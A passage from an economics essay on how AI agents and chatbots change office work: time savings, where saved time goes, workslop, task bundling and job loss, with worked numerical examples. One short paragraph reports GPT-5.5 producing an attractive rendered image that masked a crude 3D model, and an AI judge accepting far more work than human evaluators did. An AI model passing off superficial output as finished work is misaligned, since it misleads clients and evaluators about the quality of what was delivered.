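| 3% (AA-Briefcase) | 7 hours | 7.8 hours | 4.4 hours |

With a success rate like GDPval's, the person saves about 70% of the time even if every failure means starting again. With AA-Briefcase's 3% success rate, using the agent saves more than a third of the time if its failures are worth repairing, and wastes time otherwise. These examples are rough, because a human expert's work isn't always acceptable either, and the last two success rates come from models that are no longer the newest.

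The model also assumes that the person can tell good work from bad within the hour. The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom redesign in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the finished room. The 3D model was crude, but a client would have noticed only by opening it in the right program. AI judges can't yet safely replace the client. The center's AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the human evaluators did.

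The agent's running time matters less, because the person can do something else while it works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor. The faster model saves an employee about 35 minutes per task only if the employee would otherwise have waited for it to finish.

The time spent explaining a task and checking the result matters most for short tasks, which fill much of an office worker's day. At GDPval's success rate, an employee who hands a 30-minute task to AI can spend up to about 25 minutes explaining and checking and still save time. That is plenty for a routine summary, but finding out what a colleague wants can take longer.

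## Where does the saved time go?

An employee who saves an hour with AI can produce more of the same work, turn to another task, rest, or check and correct what the AI produced. Rest may be good for the employee, but it doesn't directly add to the employer's output. If the hour goes to checking, no time has been saved. Colleagues may also lose time if the result takes them longer to read than before.

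### Rest at work in South Korea

The best-known evidence that workers keep saved time for themselves comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, analysed an online survey of 5,512 workers from May and June 2025. Both work at the Bank of Korea, which funded the research. They found that 51.8% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Recent users had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%.

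About half of the recent users saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20%. Most of a typical user's saving came from a single task. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time, but a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer.

Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their output on each task, with 100 representing their output before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not report producing more. Among AI users, the share of work time spent on breaks and idleness rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

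Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In a forty-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, which is only a third of the time saved. Some people may have gone home earlier or spent the rest of the time on tasks they didn't list.

The correlation is also hard to interpret. Suppose AI lets two translators finish their usual work in 20% less time. One translates the same amount and rests, so she reports a 20% saving and no extra output. The other uses the time to translate more, so he reports 25% more output and no saving. AI helped both equally, but the one who saved more time produced less. If AI also helps some people more than others, that pushes the correlation the other way, and the two effects can cancel out. A correlation near zero could therefore come from a mixture of people who rest and people who produce more.

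Few office workers count their output, and random errors in their answers would weaken any correlation. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40.4% of those said they weren't yet used to the tools.

### Unneeded work or hidden slack?

Even if workers did rest for most of the saved time, that would show only that nobody had given them something else to do, not that the displaced work was unneeded. The work still got done, with AI doing part of it. Finding out whether anyone needed it would take a removal test.

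Perhaps the employer had no more useful work for them, or didn't know they had time to spare. An hour and a half a week is 18 minutes a day, which a manager can easily miss, and an employee who mentions it may get more work for the same pay.

Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* describes a June 2026 follow-up from the Bank of Korea that favours the second explanation. Workers in general did not turn saved time into output, but the bank found productivity gains among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI. A self-employed bookkeeper who saves an hour can take on another client and keep the fee, and has no boss to hide the saved time from. The comparison is imperfect because the self-employed can also look for customers, which a payroll clerk can't do.

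The bank also pointed out that the slowest step in a process can limit how fast the whole process runs. If a company pays its suppliers on Fridays, a clerk who finishes the invoices on Tuesday instead of Wednesday saves time, but no supplier gets paid sooner. The invoices are still necessary, and the manager may know that the clerk has finished. To gain from the saving, the company would have to change the payment schedule or give the clerk other work.

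South Korea's economy grew by 3.9% between late 2022 and mid-2025. The bank estimated that it would have grown by 4.9% if workers had used all the saved time to produce more.

### Other tasks and unchanged pay in Denmark

Danish workers gave almost the opposite account. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. Among chatbot users, 85% said they had moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure.

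The two countries may differ less than these answers suggest, because the Danish percentages count people while the Korean ones measure time. A Dane who saves an hour, spends twenty minutes on another task and rests the other forty might mention only the task. People may also be reluctant to tell a survey run with the national statistics office that they use AI to take longer breaks. Suh and Oh asked for total hours and hours of actual work, which may have made idleness easier to admit.

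Users saved the most time where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained people to use it. In these workplaces, 19% of users reported saving more than an hour a day. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, specifies that the saving is per day of use, and only 28% of workers in these workplaces used a chatbot daily.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT came out. Since then, the two groups' earnings and recorded hours have changed by about the same amount, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour. This matches the survey, in which 98% of users said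 chatbots had not affected their earnings.

These records are much better evidence on pay than on how workers used the saved time. Someone who finishes early and reads the news until five has the same recorded hours as before. Employers may have gained extra output without paying more for it, but Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts after 2022 and couldn't check. The results also cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not agents that can complete whole tasks.

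Some of the time went to work that chatbots had created. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks in workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, compared with 8% in workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Of the new tasks that involved AI, 35% were reviewing its output or making sure that people used it properly. Chatbots also created extra work for 10% of the teachers who had never used one for work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. The time a teacher spends checking an essay for passages written by AI offsets some of the time the student saved.

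### Do people end up working harder?

Faster tools can also make the working day more intense. An analyst who now has to write four reports a week instead of two may have more decisions to make and less time to think between reports. In Danish workplaces that did not promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had given them more work, either new tasks or more of the old ones.

American data suggest that working hours may have increased too. In the American Time Use Survey, people record a full day in 15-minute steps. After ChatGPT's release, work hours rose and leisure fell among people in occupations more exposed to generative AI. The comparison is between occupations rather than between AI users and non-users, so other changes in office work after the pandemic might explain some of the difference. The Danish records follow actual users and show no increase in hours, though they would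 miss unpaid evening work.

Asia Business Daily's *52% of Office Workers Say "Hiring Decreased After AI Introduction"* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 South Korean office workers conducted for a civic group, and reports in its headline that workloads stayed the same or increased. This combines two different answers. An unchanged workload could mean that AI had little effect or that people filled the time they saved.

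The evidence that people are working more intensely is suggestive at best. Extra effort within the same hours is hard to measure because payroll records don't show it, and neither does a time diary that only says "work".

### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists report much larger savings than Korean office workers do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. The average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the figure for all scientists would be lower. The savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and Google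 sells AI to scientists.

Checking takes up a substantial part of the saved time. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that 88% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it verifying AI output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has five and a quarter left, unless checking time was already subtracted to get the seven hours.

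The burden of checking depends on the field. A programmer can run the code, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a prediction is true. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that after about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The study doesn't count checks that scientists made outside ChatGPT.

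Faster work at one stage can also create a queue at the next. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

If a laboratory can run ten experiments a month and AI raises its number of promising ideas from 12 to 40, it still gets ten results. The extra ideas can still help, since the best ten of 40 should be better than the best ten of 12, but only if somebody can tell which ones are best. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

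Offices have similar queues, although people there usually wait for a decision rather than an experiment. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) raises the possibility that greater output from AI will require more coordination and decision-making. A planning department that drafts three times as many proposals will need more meetings to choose between them, unless it gets better at rejecting them early.

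### Workslop

Some output isn't worth passing on. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp introduced the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review*. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes their description of it as AI-generated content that "appears polished but lacks real substance". A typical case might be a six-page market analysis with no recommendation on which market to enter. The recipient has to work that out, ask the sender or start again.

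BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. They found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents classed 15.4% of the content they received as workslop. About 40% of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

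BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. These figures don't match, because $186 a month for each of 10,000 workers comes to $22.3 million a year. The lower total makes sense only if the $186 applies to the 40% of workers who received workslop, which makes the average for all employees about $75 a month.

BetterUp sells coaching and presents its platform as a remedy, so it benefits if companies think the problem is serious. The survey also relied on recipients to judge which documents came from AI and which lacked substance. Offices produced plenty of memos that lacked substance before 2022, and without an earlier survey nobody can tell how much of the 15.4% is new.

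A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence. Between September 2025 and March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford surveyed nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% said they had received workslop in the past month, and 55% admitted to having sent it. The second figure is more reliable because people can easily blame a colleague's bad memo on AI but have little reason to falsely admit sending workslop themselves.

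There is less evidence that AI has greatly increased the amount of text in offices. In the Copilot experiment, people replied to about as many email conversations as before. The clearest growth has been in American courts, where self-represented plaintiffs now generate far more filings. But those plaintiffs are trying to win a case, while most office workers gain nothing by sending a longer email.

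### When length no longer shows effort

The time it took to write documents used to limit how much people had to read. The project coordinator from the earlier example spends 45 minutes writing a one-page status report for fourteen people. If each takes three minutes to read it, the report takes 87 minutes in total. When an AI system drafts the report, the coordinator spends five minutes on it, and it grows to three pages because adding pages takes no extra effort. Each reader then needs nine minutes, and the total rises to 131. The coordinator saves 40 minutes, but the readers together spend 84 more. With fourteen readers, three extra minutes of reading each would be enough to cancel the coordinator's saving.

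Readers also lose information about the writer. A ten-page proposal used to show that its author thought the idea was worth several days of work, regardless of its content. Similarly, a doctor's willingness to fill in an approval form showed insurers that the doctor thought the treatment was worth the effort.

Suppose fifty employees each have an idea for a project. Ten of the ideas are strong and have a 50% chance of approval if the manager reads the proposal. The other forty have a 10% chance. Each employee knows which kind they have and would work up to 30 hours for an approval. Submitting a strong idea is therefore worth 15 hours of work, and submitting a weak one is worth 3. If a proposal takes ten hours to write, only the ten people with strong ideas will write one.

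AI then cuts the writing time to 15 minutes, and all fifty submit. The manager needs half an hour to read each proposal but has only five hours, so she picks ten at random. A weak idea now has a 2% chance of approval, but that chance is worth 36 minutes of work to its author, and the proposal takes only 15. People therefore keep submitting weak proposals, and on average only two of the ten that the manager reads are strong.

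She could have an AI system sort the proposals first. The table shows what happens if the system classifies 70% or 90% of them correctly and passes on those it rates as strong.

| | Proposals that reach the manager | Time needed to read them all | Strong ideas among the ten she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 hours | 10 |
| AI writes, nobody sorts | 50 | 25 hours | 2 |
| AI writes, 70% accurate sorting | 19 | 9.5 hours | 3.7 |
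| AI writes, 90% accurate sorting | 13 | 6.5 hours | 6.9 |

The better system undoes much of the damage. It also makes submitting a weak idea worth only about 14 minutes of work, so some people might stop doing it. But if employees learn what the system looks for and use AI to write to those criteria, it will become less accurate, and the company and its employees will be competing like litigants who file ever more pages.

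The example also leaves out a benefit of making proposals easier to write. Some people have strong ideas but write slowly or work in a second language, and they may not have submitted proposals when writing one took ten hours. If five such people now do, the company may be better off even though the manager has more to sort through.

### Can machines do the reading?

AI can both read and write, and the evidence that it saves time is strongest for reading. Scientists are already trying to use it to sort through an excess of ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) discusses Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses before experts choose which to test in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic about systems that score hypotheses on how feasible, new and valuable they are. Somebody would still have to decide how to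 weigh an easy experiment with a modest result against an expensive one that might fail.

Without using AI, a manager can also limit proposals to one page, allow each person two a year, or ask the author to defend the idea in person for ten minutes. These measures partly replace the effort of writing, which used to discourage weak proposals. The conversation also shows whether the author understands what the AI system wrote.

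Summaries could help the fourteen readers of the status report too. If an AI system shortens the three pages to a one-minute read for each person, the whole report takes 19 minutes of working time, down from 87 before AI. But each reader might get a slightly different summary, and the designer's might leave out the line about the prototype. The coordinator could instead have the AI system write one short version for everybody and spend a minute checking that it includes that line.

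## When does automating tasks remove the job?

An employer can also use saved time to employ fewer people. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 60% of a job by 80%. Those tasks then take 12% of the original working time and the other tasks still take 40%, so the whole job takes 52% as long as it did. If customers want the same amount of work, 52 people can do what 100 did. If demand grows by half, the firm needs 78.

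To keep all 100 workers, the firm would need demand to grow by 92%, which lower prices might bring about. If pay is the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by 48%. The effect on staff then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, total spending stays the same and the firm keeps all 100 workers. At 0.5 it needs 72, and at 1.5 it needs 139. Cheaper tax returns would lead few people to file more of them, but cheaper legal advice might lead many to have a lawyer check a lease they would otherwise have signed unread.

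In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". If the work takes a tenth of the time, demand must grow tenfold for everyone to keep a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses how the remark could come true for lawyers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, and the better service and lower price may both attract clients. But Gans also warns that there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

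The arithmetic works only if a firm can combine what is left of several jobs. A firm with a hundred claims clerks can do this easily, but a small company with one payroll officer and one lawyer can't merge the two jobs, even if each now takes half the week.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job made of two tasks. AI can help a worker who does both, or it can do one task itself and leave the other to a person. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and narrows the job. Employment may not fall at first, because cheaper output attracts customers. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains that jobs are lost once further price cuts bring in too little new demand. If separating the tasks is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work but a person still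 has to provide the whole service.

In Silicon Continent, Garicano names three things that make a job's tasks hard to separate. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer who calls about a small fault may turn out to have a serious problem with the account, so the firm can't decide in advance which calls to give to a machine. Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine from delicate work would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that the coordination would cost too much.

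Suppose a support team handles 100 cases that take 20 minutes each. AI saves ten minutes per case, or 1,000 minutes in total. But 30 customers come back because the AI system missed the real problem, and each of them takes an employee another 40 minutes. That adds 1,200 minutes, so the team spends 200 minutes more than it would have without AI. It would break even with 25 returning customers. If it could recognise the 30 difficult cases at the start and handle them without AI, it would save 700 minutes.

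The second is spillovers between tasks, when doing one task makes a person better at another. For example, a radiologist usually interprets a scan more accurately after talking to the patient and reading their medical history.

The third is the difficulty of measuring joint work. When an AI system drafts a contract, a person edits it and the client loses money, it can be hard to tell whose mistake caused the loss. Making one person responsible for the whole contract avoids that dispute. This is a good reason to keep some lawyers but a weaker reason to keep all of them, since one lawyer can be responsible for several contracts.

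A strong bundle also doesn't guarantee that the number of jobs stays the same. If AI lets an accountant serve 40 clients instead of 20, a firm with 400 clients needs 10 accountants instead of 20. Because their tasks depend closely on one another, the firm can't replace the accountants with software and cheaper clerks, but it would need more clients to keep all 20 employed.

A job with varied tasks can still be automated. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy (2026) reports Garicano's example of a front-desk receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but the requests are usually simple enough for a kiosk to handle.

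### Travel agents, accountants and clerks

Garicano's main historical example is the travel agent. Online booking made it easy to separate searching for flights and issuing tickets from the rest of the job, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com boom peak. Many of the remaining agents plan expensive, complicated trips. Average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, which Garicano takes as a sign that the remaining agents kept the valuable part of the job.

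A Silicon Continent reader objects that average pay could have risen because the worst-paid agents left. If six of ten agents earn 75% of the private-sector average and four earn 105%, the group averages 87%. If the six then leave and the other four fall to 99%, the group's average rises to 99% although nobody's relative pay has risen. The fall in employment is therefore stronger evidence for the theory than the rise in pay.

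Accountants are a more encouraging case. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and official projections are still better for them than for bookkeeping clerks. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas interpreting tax law for a particular client and signing an audit are not.

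The history of clerks shows that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work in both jobs, such as arithmetic and spotting discrepancies, yet accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether the lost tasks were the easier or the harder part of the job. If computers take over the easy part, the remaining work needs more expertise, so wages can rise while fewer people qualify. If they take over the hard part, more people can do what is left, and wages fall.

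*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) summarises a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. They found that automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only where it lowered the expertise a job required. Their wage finding agrees with Autor and Thompson, but in Autor and Thompson's account employment can grow when a job becomes easier to enter. An exposure score would not show whether automation lowers the expertise required, because it counts the tasks AI can do without identifying which ones made the worker hard to replace.

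Freelance markets should show the effects on weak bundles early, because clients there can buy a single task. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compared job postings with ChatGPT use. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, content writing's share of postings fell by almost a third, to 1.3%, and data entry and transcription's share fell by about a fifth, to 1.1%. The share for video and animation rose.

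Between early 2023 and late 2025, categories of work that were relatively common in ChatGPT use tended to lose share of postings on Upwork, while those that were relatively rare tended to gain it. This pattern held for 43 of 63 categories. A category can lose share even as the number of jobs in it grows.

Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others, in less familiar combinations. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of others in the same category and month. So some clients seem to be buying broader projects while others stop buying simple pieces of text. However, broader projects may have cost more even before AI.

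### Chains of automated steps

Garicano and colleagues ask whether AI can take one task out of a job, while Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, ask how many consecutive steps it can do without a human check in between. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain, with each result feeding into the next, and the data scientist would check only the finished report.

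Because a chain of automated steps needs only one check, it can make sense to automate a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist can find the data in 20 minutes, but needs 25 to check data that AI has found. Automating that step alone wouldn't save her time. Checking a report takes 30 minutes, and AI gets the analysis and draft right in 80% of attempts. If she finds the data herself and asks for new reports until one passes, she spends an average of 20 + 30/0.8 = 57.5 minutes. If AI also finds the data, with a 90% success rate, only 72% of its reports will be right, but her average falls to 30/0.72, or about 42 minutes.

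In this example, handing over the data step is worthwhile once AI succeeds at it more than about 65% of the time, so an improvement from 60% to 70% would change her job even if an earlier one from 40% to 60% had not. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect long periods with little visible effect, followed by sudden reorganisations. This is one reason to be careful with reassuring employment figures. Brookings also calls findings from current data "weak signals about the future".

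The example also assumes that she notices every bad report. If she misses some, a longer chain adds steps where errors can start without adding a chance to catch them.

Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can differ a lot in how much of the work AI actually does, because the order of the tasks matters too. A lecturer can delegate background research, slides and examples together and check the result once. A tutor does similar tasks in the middle of a conversation with a student, so AI would have to hand the work back every few minutes.

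Demirer and colleagues tested this by combining ratings of AI exposure with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Among equally exposed occupations, AI did a smaller share of the steps in those whose exposed steps were scattered. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step if it did the neighbouring ones. The results fit the theory, but a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and Claude's users include an unusually high number of programmers.

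Chains also change which skills an employer has to pay for. The June 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a job's wage bill as the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. Someone who both analyses data and presents findings therefore costs more per hour, even in hours that use only one of those skills. Once AI does the analysis, the worker needs only enough skill to judge the result. The employer may then hire someone cheaper, or give the checking to a worker who already has other tasks.

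### When firms redraw jobs

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) explains job boundaries by the cost of expertise and the difficulty of passing on context. In his model, the most expert task in a job sets the wage for the whole job. A law firm therefore wastes money when a senior lawyer files documents, but a clerk who takes over the filing has to work out what the lawyer already knows. AI that makes this context easier to pass on can move the boundary between their jobs without automating any task.

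When a machine takes over a task, the job can shrink or grow. It tends to split if the machine has a standard interface that makes the work easy to hand from one person to another. It can widen if using the machine well requires knowledge the jobholder already has.

Gans also finds that the bundle that protects a senior job can eliminate a junior one. Suppose a senior lawyer who costs 100 euros an hour spends half an hour explaining what to look for in the files for a case, and a paralegal who costs 30 euros an hour then spends five hours summarising them. The summary costs 200 euros. With AI, the lawyer can produce it in an hour for 100 euros, without having to brief a paralegal. The lawyer's job is safe and now includes an extra task, but the paralegal has lost five hours of work.

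A firm could therefore keep all its senior lawyers and still stop hiring juniors. Coy reports that Garicano thinks junior staff have always done dull work for low pay in exchange for training. If that work is worth nothing, they have less to offer, and Garicano suggests that universities will have to provide more of the training.

Changing the tasks in a job also helps some people with the same title and hurts others. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database into 38 groups. They then used the pay and job changes of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how good different workers are at each group of tasks. For example, someone who earns well in a job made up mostly of coding is probably good at coding, and their pay in a job that also involves writing gives a clue to their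 writing ability.

They then projected what would happen if language models automated the most exposed tasks. In office and administrative jobs, people who specialise in processing information would tend to leave for other occupations and earn less. Colleagues who are better at coordinating work or dealing with customers would stay and earn more, because those tasks would fill more of their day. The largest gains would go to people whose weakness at processing information had kept them out of these jobs.

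This is a projection. Freund and Mann assume that one person must do all of an occupation's tasks and that the prices of its output stay fixed, so they leave out two of the main ways jobs could disappear: firms splitting up the tasks, and customers paying less for the output. The projection still shows why average pay in an exposed occupation is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular clerk.

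Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found evidence of this adjustment in data on AI from 2010 to 2023. Demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose. But at the same average exposure, workers did better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because they could put more effort into the others. Firms that became more productive also hired more people, so the overall effect on employment was small. Current AI systems can do far more of an office worker's tasks, which leaves workers fewer tasks to move to.

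### Work that isn't worth automating

Some work might stay with people even if AI could do all of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and his examples include energy, logistics and science. He calls work supplementary if it can stay at the same level while everything else expands, and his examples include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

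Restrepo argues that in the long run the economy automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back growth, but that it need not automate all supplementary work. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an hour of a hotel receptionist's work could produce 40 euros' worth of something else. The hotel has no reason to automate the work if people will do it for 15 euros, but it would have one if their pay rose above 40 euros.

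The cost of computing thus protects some jobs but limits their pay. Total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But as computing power grows, labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working in the AGI world, whereas today the economy would collapse.

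Fortune's headline on Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, is stronger than Restrepo's paper. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Supplementary work can also still be useful. People would notice if courts closed, even if the economy could keep growing with the same number of judges.

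The argument applies only where a person costs less than the computing power needed to replace them. It therefore covers little ordinary office work, since an AI system can already draft a routine letter for far less than a clerk's time costs. It is more likely to apply to work that needs a great deal of computing or a machine that can act in the physical world.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the conclusion that people would not be missed. It argues that human verification is the real limit on growth, because unchecked AI agents can produce work that only appears valuable. People would therefore remain essential for setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all valuable work, which would include the checking. The two papers disagree mainly about whether AI can ever verify its own work well enough, which neither can settle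 with a model.

### What would make a strong bundle weak?

Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, expect change much sooner than most of these economists do. According to Silicon Continent, Amodei said on Fox News in 2026 that AI would eliminate as many as half of entry-level office jobs in the next one to five years, and named finance, consulting, law and technology. In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months.

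Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, but Fortune (2026) presented it as a forecast about jobs when it wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck". Both executives also sell AI to companies. TechSpot reports that Suleyman said Microsoft expects to win a large share of the business market with "professional-grade AGI".

Amodei's forecast could come true even if AI can't do any job completely. In the example of the 100 workers, AI left 40% of the tasks untouched, but the firm could still manage with 48% fewer people if demand stayed the same. Entry-level jobs also include much of the preparatory work that AI does best. Garicano replies that Amodei confuses automating tasks with eliminating jobs. This argument works well for experienced accountants but less well for juniors, because a senior colleague using AI may be able to take over their tasks.

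In the model Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues present in *Labor, Despite AI*, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% even if AI becomes 90% cheaper to adopt and workers' exposure to it grows ninefold, because people retrain. This result is partly compatible with Amodei's forecast, since half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while unemployment stays low if the people who would have taken them become nurses or electricians.

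How long strong bundles last depends largely on how much time hand-offs take. The table shows how much staff time the same support team needs for its 100 cases under different conditions.

| Situation | Customers who come back | Extra time for each | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2,000 minutes |
| AI as in the first example | 30 | 40 minutes | 2,200 minutes |
| Better AI | 10 | 40 minutes | 1,400 minutes |
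| Cheaper hand-offs | 30 | 15 minutes | 1,450 minutes |
| AI handles every case completely | 0 | – | 0 minutes |

Better AI makes fewer mistakes that a person has to fix. Hand-offs take less time if the system gives the employee an accurate summary, so the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. Either change turns a loss of 200 minutes into a saving of more than 500. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises Garicano's warning that falling coordination costs could leave only "shells of jobs", which would pay less because many more people could do them.

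Full automation removes the hand-offs. It also makes spillovers between tasks a reason to replace the worker. If talking to the patient helps a radiologist read the scan, it should also help an AI system that does both. Employers would then have a reason to give the system the whole bundle of tasks, and a job that had been hard to automate one task at a time could be eliminated all at once.

Radiologists are a common example of a strong bundle, because demand for them is high ten years after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would replace them. But Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that the law prohibits patients from replacing a human radiologist with AI. Radiologists' continued employment is therefore weak evidence about project managers and marketing staff, who have no such legal protection.

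## What happened when organisations cut the people?

Some organisations have lost a large part of their staff at once, which gives a rough test of whether the work was necessary. The test is rough because a layoff removes whole jobs, including their useful tasks, and the remaining staff take on some of those tasks. Managers also tend to change prices, products or policies at about the same time, so it is hard to say what caused any later success or failure.

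### Six months without banks

A pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970. In *Utopia for Realists*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who shares much of Graeber's outlook, compares the closure with a February 1968 strike by New York's refuse collectors, which left rubbish piled in the streets and ended after nine days. Ireland's economy held up well without most of its bankers for six and a half months.

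People managed because they kept writing cheques. Nobody could clear a cheque until the banks reopened, so anyone who accepted one had to judge whether it would be honoured. The economist Antoin Murphy, who studied the closure, found that much of this judging was done by shopkeepers and publicans, who knew their customers well.

Some of the banks' work therefore continued during the closure, whereas a proper removal test requires it to stop. Publicans judged whether customers could pay, which is a large part of banking, and did it for nothing. When the banks' staff came back, they took months to process the backlog of cheques. The closure shows that a country of three million people could get by on trust for half a year when everyone expected the banks to reopen. It is weak evidence about a permanent closure, or about work with slower effects, such as deciding which businesses should get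 a ten-year loan.

### Secretaries and the personal computer

Secretarial jobs declined much more gradually. The United States lost about 1.6 million secretarial and administrative assistant jobs, or roughly 40%, in the first two decades of this century, according to a count The Wall Street Journal published in 2020. Computers, email and online booking let managers type their own letters and arrange their own travel, so firms needed fewer secretaries.

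Some of the work disappeared. Nobody retypes a page to correct one word any more, and few people dictate letters. But somebody still has to book flights and fill in expense claims, and now it is often the manager. Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, found this pattern in a study of 20 departments at five large American companies, published in 1992. Managers and professionals were doing so much support work that he thought the companies could cut their staff costs by about 15% by employing more support staff and fewer professionals.

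Suppose a secretary who costs 30 euros an hour spends 40 hours a week on travel bookings and expense claims for ten managers. That work costs the firm 1,200 euros a week. If the firm dismisses the secretary, and the managers, who cost 80 euros an hour, each spend four hours a week on the same work, it takes up 3,200 euros' worth of their time. But the payroll falls by 1,200 euros a week, because the managers' pay stays the same. Anyone who looked only at the payroll would conclude that the secretary had been unnecessary.

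### Twitter after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following April he told the BBC that he had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Most of those who left did so before AI systems could do much of their work, so the case tests whether Twitter was overstaffed, not whether automation could replace them.

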